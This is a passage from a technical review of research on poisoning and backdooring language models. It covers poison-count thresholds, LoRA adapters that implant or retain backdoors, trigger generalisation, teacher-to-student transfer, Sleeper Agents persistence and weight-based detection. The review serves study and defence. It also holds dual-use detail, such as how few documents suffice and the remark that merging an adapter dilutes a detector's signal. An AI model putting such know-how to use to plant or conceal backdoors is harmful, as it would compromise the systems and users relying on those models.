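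With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. (The failures also serve as a rough clean reference, because they show that the trigger string does not cause gibberish by itself.)

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the smallest and largest models' training data, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx0.00016\%$$

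The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to match the smallest model's poisoning rate.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

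Earlier work on pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled as much as 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

The study's abstract gives a range of 6 to 260 billion training tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on half the usual amount of data used 6 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents made up 0.007% of its training data.

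"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment measured the threshold only coarsely. At every model size it lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without being detected. Since the amount of training data grew 22-fold, the threshold would then grow as roughly the 0.3 power of the amount of data. At that rate, poisoning a training set 100 times larger would take about four times as many documents, which is still a tiny number. The curves for different sizes also looked alike throughout training, especially with 500 poisoned documents, which suggests that the threshold rose by less than a factor of 2.5.

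When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, larger training sets take more work to audit. An auditor who could recognise the poison and read a random 1% of the documents would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, whatever the size of the set. But that 1% is 120 million tokens for the smallest model here and 2.6 billion for the largest.

### How densely the poison is packed

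Souly and colleagues studied the spread of poisoned data through training using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed pre-training from the halfway point, with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

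The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At a given density (the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch), the number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned ones would be spread over five updates at a density of 10%, but would all fall in one update at 50%.

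They also trained three checkpoints, which had already seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, on batches of only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate, all three reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered. Those four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents that worked in the other experiment. However, the behaviours differ too much for an exact comparison.

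Poisoned documents would probably be much sparser in a real attack on pre-training. If 250 were spread evenly over Pythia's full run of 143,000 batches, one would appear about every 570 batches. Souly and colleagues found that density had an effect only when each batch contained many poisoned examples, so density is unlikely to change the result for scattered documents.

### More clean data in fine-tuning

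Fine-tuning experiments can vary the amount of clean data by a larger factor without changing the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of them poisoned to implant a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They ran each combination of dataset size and number of poisoned examples five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the hundredfold increase in data had little effect.

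The result was the same with GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

An equation fitted to the Llama results puts a number on how weak the effect of the dataset is. With n examples, of which k are poisoned,

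$$\text{ASR}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. For an ASR of 50%, the equation requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The increase is the same for any other target:

$$\Delta k=\frac{\ln(\ln100{,}000/\ln1{,}000)}{-\ln0.86}\approx3.4$$

The equation only summarizes these runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. With the coefficients as printed, their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts an ASR of 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 needed in the runs. Rounding may explain the difference, since a coefficient of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63 examples.

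The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 90 to 20. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because developers often train larger models at lower learning rates. Bowen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same rate for all their open models, though a single rate may suit some sizes better than others.

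The content of the clean data probably matters too. In the Llama experiment, the examples that directly opposed the backdoor were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. The data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which do little to make the model unlearn the trigger. If a dataset contained many correct answers to prompts with the trigger, an attacker might well need more poisoned examples.

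The fine-tuning experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues on code, and by Clarke and colleagues on number lists, also suggest that clean data does not simply dilute a backdoor.

### Tests from 2026

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) kept the poisoning rate fixed while increasing the amount of training data. They pre-trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The poison praised one company over a competitor, and the researchers measured how often each model preferred the praised company. The poison contained no trigger, so this is evidence about learning from poisoned data in general.

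At a rate of 0.1%, the poison shifted the preference by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size, compared with a clean model of the same size. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. It would be easy to conclude that larger models are more susceptible when poison is scarce. But the larger models also saw more of it. Multiplying the rate by the amount of training data gives pairs of runs with nearly the same number of poisoned tokens:

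| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Within each pair, the larger model had a tenth of the poisoning rate and about the same shift. The count therefore predicts the result much better than the rate does, as it did for Souly and colleagues, with a different behaviour and much smaller models. (After clean instruction tuning, the larger models kept less of the shift.)

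In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into tool-using assistants. The backdoor made an assistant take an action the attacker had chosen. With one type of trigger, the success rate rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. With another, it rose from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. These are averages over three seeds, and clean models never took the action.

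This is the strongest effect of size in any of these experiments, but two features of the design make it harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model took the action in at least one of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, the success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% would correspond to 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per attempt. The true averages are higher if some prompts work much better than others. The researchers also measured success after the clean training, so a larger model may have learned the backdoor better, kept more of it, or both.

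Because all the models were trained on the same amount of data, the smaller ones also got more data relative to their size. The smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest got 25. A developer following the usual rule for matching data to model size would have trained the smallest model on only 12 billion tokens and, at the same poisoning rate, on much less poisoned data.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result from Souly and colleagues does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as leaking data, in a leading model. It points out that they tested only a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, and that their largest model was far smaller than today's leading models.

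Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for their 4-billion-parameter model to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used. After all the clean training, the backdoor's success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% for the same seed at the full poisoning rate. But these documents were much shorter than Souly and colleagues', at about 200 tokens each. Together they made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment. The low success rate could mean that a more complex behaviour needs more poison, or that clean training removed most of what the model had learned. But it comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did no better, at 0.8%.

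No 2026 replication appears to have pre-trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters while controlling the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) also varied model size, but it measured damage to performance on ordinary text instead of a backdoor.

### Separating size from data

| Experiment | Parameters | Same at every size | Changes with size | Result for larger models |
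|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, James Bond as positive | 770 million to 11 billion | Data, rate and count | – | More misclassification up to 3 billion, then a ceiling |
| Wan and colleagues, repeating the trigger | 770 million to 11 billion | Data, rate and count | – | Less damage at 11 billion |
| Bowen and colleagues, code backdoor | 1.5 to 72 billion | Data, rate and count | – | Slightly higher score, not significant |
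| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Data, rate and count | – | Much higher success after clean training |
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | 0.6 to 13 billion | Count, tokens per parameter | More data, lower rate | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues, no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Rate, tokens per parameter | More data, higher count | Same at 0.1%, larger shift at 0.001% |

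The findings of Wan et al., Bowen et al. and Souly et al. are compatible, because only Souly et al. gave the larger models more clean data. At equal data, larger models often learn more from the same poison, though the evidence for backdoors is mixed. When the data grows with the model, the same few poisoned documents make up a much smaller share of the text, but the larger model still learns from them.

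When a model is fine-tuned on a fixed dataset, a larger one may be somewhat more susceptible to backdoors, and there is little reason to expect it to be safer. Adding unrelated clean data does little to prevent backdoors at any model size. In pre-training, Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier with scale, since a larger collection of web text offers more places to plant the same number of poisoned documents. That argument would hold even if model size had no effect on how models learn.

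It is still unclear whether size has such an effect in pre-training. If larger models needed far less poison and clean data made no difference, the 13-billion-parameter model should have learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but it did not. Either size reduces the poison needed by less than a factor of 2.5, or the extra clean data partly cancels the effect of size. The runs with half and twice the usual data suggest that clean data has little effect, but they cover only a fourfold range and the two smaller models. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model received, with several poison counts between 100 and 250, would help distinguish these explanations.

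## Adapters, full fine-tuning and later clean training

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many builders train a LoRA adapter instead. Poisoned data might implant a backdoor more easily through an adapter than through full fine-tuning, and clean training through an adapter might fail to remove a backdoor already in the model. Researchers have directly compared the two training methods for removal, but hardly at all for implantation.

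### What an adapter changes

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two narrower ones:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The builder chooses the rank r and the constant α. With d = 4 and r = 1, the product might be

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1&2\\6&0&2&4\\0&0&0&0\\-3&0&-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

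Here B and A together contain 8 trainable numbers, while W contains 16. The reduction is much greater in real models. An attention matrix in BERT-large has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 1,024 × 8 = 16,384 weights, which is 1.6% as many.

Every row of the small BA above is a multiple of A, so the update can respond to only one feature of the input and move the output in only one direction. A rank-8 adapter can respond to eight features and move the output in eight directions. But rank does not limit the size of the update, since doubling every number in B doubles BA and leaves its rank at one.

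### Removing a backdoor with clean training

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* tests backdoor removal in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. The researchers implanted a backdoor in each model by full fine-tuning on data similar to what a customer might use, with 1,500 poisoned examples. Every model had an ASR above 95% before clean training. The table gives the ASR afterwards for a rare-word trigger. RoRA is the researchers' modified version of LoRA.

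| Model | Clean training data | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | RoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Film reviews | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.48 |
| BERT-large | Product reviews | 43.17 | 92.58 | 2.70 |
| BERT-large | Grammar judgements | 99.62 | 100.00 | 4.85 |
| RoBERTa-large | Film reviews | 13.75 | 99.74 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa-large | Product reviews | 46.08 | 99.93 | 7.28 |
| RoBERTa-large | Grammar judgements | 99.86 | 100.00 | 5.69 |
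| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.66 | 100.00 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA | Product reviews | 99.58 | 100.00 | 4.37 |
| LLaMA | Grammar judgements | 100.00 | 100.00 | 30.24 |

Ordinary LoRA barely weakened the backdoor. Its lowest ASR across both triggers tested (the other was an inserted sentence) was 84%. Full fine-tuning on clean data did better on average, but ASR was still above 90% in 8 of the 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, so a customer can't assume that it removes the backdoor.

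The grammar results are hard to interpret without a clean model trained the same way for comparison. The attacker's target was label 0, which marks a sentence as unacceptable in that dataset. Inserting a meaningless word into a correct sentence may well make it unacceptable, in which case the attacker's label is right and even a clean model would often give it.

The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning does not completely isolate the adapter's effect. The two methods can need different learning rates, and the researchers chose from rates that differed a hundredfold to make sure training converged. They also copied the results for both methods from an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, while the RoRA figures are the best of several runs of their own. Still, these details seem unlikely to explain all of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is 22 to 86 points on film reviews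 with the word trigger.

### Why the backdoor survives

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* argues that low-rank updates fail to overwrite backdoors because they are too weak and point in the wrong directions, not because they have too little capacity, which is the usual explanation.

The researchers measure strength by the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most that it can lengthen any input vector. In BERT and RoBERTa, they found that this value was far smaller for the adapter's update than for the original weights, in every layer they plotted. For a simple linear classifier, they then derived a scale s above which the adapter overrides the backdoor:

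$$s^{*}=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{W}}{\sigma_{BA}}$$

Here σ_W is the largest singular value of the original weights, and σ_BA is the largest singular value of the update. The strength of the backdoor, ρ_bd, is how hard the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of their maximum possible push. ρ_cl is how hard the update pushes a clean input towards the correct label, and ρ_tr is how much adding the trigger can change that push, both as fractions of the update's maximum. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

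The adapter needs a larger scale if the original weights are much stronger than the update, if the backdoor is strong, or if the update reacts to the trigger almost as much as it favours the right answer. Leaving out a common factor, the original weights push the output towards the attacker's label by at most ρ_bd σ_W, and the adapter pushes it back by at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_BA. The threshold is the scale s at which these two bounds are equal.

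Suppose σ_W is 20, σ_BA is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.6, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.2. The threshold is then (0.6 / 0.3) × (20 / 0.5) = 80. If the update reacts more to the trigger, so that ρ_tr is 0.4, the threshold rises to 240. The BERT adapters in the study had α = 16 and a rank of 8, which gives a scale of only 2.

The proof assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd, but the argument works only if it is at most that strong. Treating ρ_bd as an upper limit fixes this error. A more important limitation is that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An adapter below the threshold could still remove the backdoor, so the low strength of ordinary adapters does not prove that weakness is why they fail.

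Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the scale of a trained LLaMA adapter. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales, then dropped sharply at larger ones. Since the rank and training were the same throughout, the experiment isolates the effect of the update's strength. Increasing the scale isn't much of a remedy, though, because at a scale of 128 the model also became less accurate on clean inputs.

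The evidence on direction is less direct. The adapter's main direction had a low but nonzero similarity to the main directions of the original weights. The researchers suggest that some of the original weights' main directions are sensitive to the trigger, but they did not identify which.

RoRA tries to correct both problems. During training, it randomly drops part of the original weights so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself, and it penalises overlap between the update and the original weights' directions. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers to match the strength of the original weights. The researchers also tested two of these parts separately on film reviews:

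| Model and trigger | LoRA: ASR (%) | Dropping weights only (%) | Overlap penalty only (%) | Full RoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, word | 99.74 | 10.34 | 13.42 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09 | 65.68 | 93.84 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, word | 100.00 | 22.99 | 77.45 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100.00 | 12.76 | 98.35 | 11.88 |

The overlap penalty had no useful effect on the sentence trigger, which suggests that avoiding the original directions matters less than making the adapter learn more of the task. The researchers note that their poisoned models often did well on the customer's task before any clean training (BERT scored 86% on product reviews), so an adapter had little left to learn. That cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA scored only 51% on film reviews before clean training, about the same as guessing, and LoRA raised this to 96% while leaving the ASR at 100%.

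RoRA's adapters had the same ranks as the ordinary ones, so its results show that low rank doesn't always prevent backdoor removal. Rank may still matter for ordinary LoRA, since the researchers varied it only for RoRA. RoRA's success depends on settings that a customer would struggle to choose. Dropping 10% of LLaMA's original weights gave an ASR of 2%, but dropping 5% gave 54%, and a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR.

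### Implanting a backdoor through an adapter

A small adapter can still learn a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* used rank-16 adapters to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a model disregard its instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. The poisoned examples were injections that began by citing an RFC (a numbered internet standard) and were labelled "harmless".

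With 10 poisoned examples, the ASR was 1.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. It rose steeply between 15 and 24, where the study used three seeds for each count:

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set (%) | Mean ASR (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 3.2 | 45.6 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| 22 | 3.9 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| 23 | 4.0 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
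| 24 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 6.4 |

The study's minimum for a reliable backdoor is 4.2%, which is 23 poisoned examples divided by 546 clean ones. As a share of the whole training set, it is 4.0%. Neither percentage is likely to hold for larger datasets, because fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share. The minimum could therefore be well below 1% in a dataset of 10,000 examples.

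The seeds made the most difference at 22 poisoned examples. The study attributes the variation to which injections were chosen for poisoning, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so any of the three could be the cause. The results varied even more in Llama 3.2 1B, where 25 poisoned examples gave an ASR of roughly 30% with one seed and about 90% or more with the other two. A later re-evaluation lowered some of these figures.

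Halving the adapter rank from 16 to 8 weakened the backdoor. With 25 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. The study kept α at 16, so raising the rank from 8 to 32 also cut the scale α/r from 2 to 0.5. If a larger scale helps an adapter learn, the test understates the effect of rank. The rank-16 result appears to come from a single seed, though the three-seed averages for 23 and 24 poisoned examples are close to it.

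The lower rank is weak protection in any case. The rank-16 adapters reached the same ASR, about 53%, with 18 or 19 poisoned examples, so the lower rank offset only about six poisoned examples. The study did not test whether a few more would have made the rank-8 backdoor reliable.

None of these experiments includes full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether an adapter makes a backdoor easier or harder to implant than full fine-tuning does. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA was a poor defence at normal settings, so an adapter's small size doesn't by itself make it safe.

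### Which part of the trigger the model learns

The same study added 42 prefixes to test prompts to find out what else would set off the backdoor. In a Qwen adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, the exact trigger had an ASR of 100% and citations of other RFCs averaged 96%. Citations of other technical standards, with the same sentence structure and a section number, averaged 17%. The adapter had mostly learned to respond to the token "RFC".

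Two of the three Llama 3.2 1B adapters trained on the same data responded instead to the trigger's opening word, "per". Prefixes that began with lowercase "per" had an average ASR of about 90%, compared with less than 10% for other prefixes. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, apparently because the tokeniser makes "per" the first token of that word.

The study then tested a longer trigger, made mainly of common words, on Qwen. The average ASR with 25 poisoned examples fell to 79%, and the only other prefixes that set off the backdoor were close variants of the trigger. The two triggers differed in length, word frequency and meaning, so the reason for these changes is unclear. An auditor who tries likely phrases on an adapter would have a fair chance of setting off the first backdoor by accident, especially in Llama, but hardly any chance of setting off the second.

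### From teacher to student

A model can also acquire a backdoor from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the attacker's output. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3.5-9B "teacher" to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The teacher then generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on about 90,000 of them. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

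The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names, and the students on 23.5%. Neither did so when the prompt had a male name or no name. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, each with its own teacher and number sequences. The result also depended heavily on the adapters:

| Teacher's adapter | Student's adapter | French answers to female names |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, attention layers only | Rank 8, attention layers only | 23.5% |
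| Rank 8, all modules | Rank 8, all modules | Never above 1.0% |
| Rank 8, all modules | Rank 32, all modules | Below 1.0% |
| Rank 1, all modules | Rank 1, all modules | 3.5% |

"All modules" means the attention layers and the feed-forward layers that follow them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that transfer weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows, but the last row fits poorly with this. In a standard transformer whose feed-forward layers are three times as wide as its attention layers, a rank-1 adapter on all modules has about a third as many parameters as a rank-8 adapter on attention alone. It should therefore have transferred the backdoor better, but it transferred it less well. Which layers the adapter changes probably matters too.

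Most of these comparisons changed both the teacher and the student, so the difference could come from the teacher's numbers or from how the student learned from them. Only the rank 32 test changed the student alone, and both of its results were at or below 1%, too low to show whether a higher rank weakens transfer. Dubiński and colleagues also do not say how many seeds they used for the last three rows.

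A similar pattern appeared when the teacher passed on the ability to count letters, which involved no trigger. Students gained an average of 32.5 points over three runs with attention-only adapters and 16.8 points with adapters on all modules. Again, the adapter placement changed in both the teacher and the student.

Training on the numbers alone, without the probabilities, needed far more data. After training on 4.5 million sequences, one student answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with trained female names, down from 17.0% two checkpoints earlier. Its teacher, adapter and batch size also differed from those in the main experiment, so the extra data was not the only change. Still, if another model wrote the training data, a builder can't rule out a backdoor by searching the data for suspicious words.

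### Checking the adapter file

A separate adapter gives an auditor something small to inspect, but the results depend on the rank the builder chose. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that the variation in update size between modules perfectly separated clean from poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapters at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. However, the threshold that worked at rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. In Qwen 7B, the same measure had a ROC-AUC of 0.645, because different seeds changed the adapters more than the poison did.

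Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, had more success with a detector that combined 20 measurements of one layer's attention updates. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families. The size of the update was among the weakest signals. The concentration of its singular values was among the stronger ones, but it was close to useless in the Qwen 1.5B study. The choice of clean adapters may explain some of this, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight different datasets, which would make the update sizes vary, while the Qwen study used the same task for clean and poisoned adapters. An auditor would need clean adapters of the same rank, on the same base model and preferably for the same task.

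Merging an adapter into the base model can make a backdoor harder to find. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitor activity inside the adapter for sudden spikes and report that this method rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs in their tests. They argue that merging dilutes this signal, so a builder who merges a downloaded adapter should keep the original file.

### Later training and model size

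The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), led by the AI company Anthropic. Its models wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on the year stated in the prompt. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

Work from 2026 supports the finding that backdoors can survive clean training, but it does not settle how model size affects this. The previous section described two sets of pre-training experiments. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, backdoors had higher success rates in larger models after clean training, but those models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of a planted preference that had no trigger.

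In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, all the models began with an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%, which makes it easier to compare how much they retained. After full fine-tuning on film reviews, LLaMA's ASR for the word trigger was between those of BERT and RoBERTa. On product reviews, it was more than twice as high as either. But LLaMA had only 5 epochs of clean training, while BERT and RoBERTa had 20, so its larger size may not be the reason for the higher ASR.

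BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have nearly the same number of parameters and were trained for the same number of epochs. On film reviews, BERT kept an ASR of 78% and RoBERTa only 14%, but on product reviews they finished within three points of each other. Since models of nearly the same size can differ this much on one dataset and not on another, it is risky to infer an effect of size from a handful of models.

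## Theories of why some models learn triggers more easily

The spectral account of LoRA is meant to explain why a backdoor survives clean training. Three other theories cover how fast a model learns a trigger, how far a backdoored model's behaviour departs from a clean one's, and how much poisoning damages a model's ordinary predictions. If these theories held for text models, a builder could judge some choices without training hundreds of models to compare them. Only the theory of damage was tested on text in the work that proposed it, and that theory does not predict whether a backdoor works.

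### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, start with a clean classifier and gradually raise the weight β of the poisoned examples from 0 to 1:

$$w^{*}(\beta)=\arg\min_{w}\ L(D_c,w)+\beta\,L(D_p,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

D_c and D_p are again the clean and poisoned examples, L is the error and w is the set of weights. Ω(w) is a regularisation penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, and λ sets its strength. For each β, the researchers find the best weights and measure the error on triggered test inputs, counting the attacker's label as correct. The backdoor learning curve plots this error against β. The faster the curve falls, the more easily the model learns the trigger.

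The backdoor learning slope is the curve's gradient at β = 0:

$$\left.\frac{\partial L_{\text{trig}}}{\partial\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}=-\,g_{\text{trig}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{p}$$

Here g_p is the gradient of the error on the poisoned training examples, g_trig is the gradient on the triggered test inputs, and H is the curvature of the training objective. H⁻¹ is large in directions where neither the clean data nor the penalty constrains the weights much. A model therefore learns a trigger quickly if the poisoned examples push the weights in one of these directions.

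The slope is a sum of influence functions, which come from robust statistics and estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to −(2/π) arctan(slope), so 0 means the model does not start to learn the backdoor and values near 1 mean it learns the backdoor very fast.

A model with only two weights shows why regularisation matters. The weight u responds to the ordinary evidence in a review, and v responds to the trigger. A clean positive review gets a score of u and should get 1. A poisoned negative review gets v − u and should also get 1, because the attacker relabelled it. With squared errors, a penalty of ½λ(u² + v²) and 1,000 clean reviews, training gives these results:

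| λ | Poisoned reviews | u | v | Score of a triggered negative review | Rescaled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.82 | +0.82 (positive) | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.17 | −0.72 (negative) | 0.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 | +0.09 (positive) | 0.84 |

The strong penalty hardly affects u, which 1,000 reviews support, but nearly eliminates v, which only ten support. With 100 poisoned reviews instead of ten, the same penalty no longer prevents the backdoor.

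In this model, the trigger flips the label once the number of poisoned reviews exceeds λu. Since u is close to 1, the threshold is about λ poisoned reviews, however many clean reviews there are. This holds only if the trigger is absent from the clean data and λ stays fixed as the dataset grows. If training minimises the average error instead of the total, the same penalty is equivalent to a λ that grows with the dataset, and the threshold becomes a constant poisoning rate.

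Cinà and colleagues report a similar effect in real classifiers. They trained support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers to distinguish pairs of image classes, with 1,500 training images per pair and usually 10% poison. The settings that gave high accuracy on clean images and a low ASR mostly had strong regularisation, and there were fewer such settings when triggers were larger or more visible. Influence functions supported the explanation. In weakly regularised classifiers, many of the training images that most influenced a prediction contained the trigger, but in strongly regularised ones they did not.

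The evidence for neural networks is weaker. The formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum for every β, which is reasonable for the simpler classifiers but not for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues therefore estimated the slope for the image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by retraining them with a small β. The lowest ASR in the eight runs they list was 42%, so none of them combined high accuracy with a low ASR.

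The slope was also a poor guide to the ASR. It is measured at the start of the curve and may not predict where the curve ends. After ten epochs, ResNet-18 had a rescaled slope of 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the ASR was 42% with 5% and 88% with 15%. After 50 epochs with 5% poison, the slope was higher, at 0.9986, but the ASR was only 53%.

All these experiments used images, so they did not test the claim that a builder can find accurate but less susceptible settings for text models.

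### Task distance

The second theory is about detectability. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, describe a model's task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs. They argue that a backdoor is easier to detect the further its distribution lies from the clean one. Their measure is equivalent to the total variation distance:

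$$d(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-Q(x,y)\big|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the next example, the attacker wants triggered negative reviews to come out as positive:

| Input and output | Clean task (%) | Backdoor task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, positive | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| No trigger, negative | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| Trigger, negative | 1.0 | 0.0 |
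| Trigger, positive | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The differences add up to 9.6 points, so the distance is half that, or 0.048. Someone who saw one random labeled review, equally likely to have come from either task, could correctly guess which task produced it at most 52.4% of the time.

Tang and colleagues split the distance into three factors:

- r is how common triggered inputs are in the backdoor task, relative to the ordinary inputs they come from. It rises with the poisoning rate.
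- κ is how much rarer triggered inputs are than those ordinary inputs in clean data.
- Δ is how much the output changes on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.

(They write β for r and S for Δ.) In the example, r is 0.1, κ is 50 and Δ is 1. The distance also depends on p_B, the share of inputs that the attacker targets, which is 0.5 here. Their theorem gives limits for the distance when triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor task as in clean data:

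$$\left(\frac{r}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)p_B\ \le\ d\ \le\ \frac{r}{Z}\,p_B$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and equals 1 − p_B/κ + r p_B, or 1.04 in the example.

The lower limit is wrong. If the backdoor worked on only 40% of triggered reviews, Δ would be 0.4 and the left-hand side would be 0.042, but the actual distance would be 0.038. The left-hand expression is an upper limit, and replacing 1 − Δ with 1 gives a valid lower one. The three factors still determine the range, but Δ can matter less than the theorem implies. In this example, weakening the backdoor from 100% to 40% reduces the distance by only a fifth, because most of the distance comes from how often the trigger appears.

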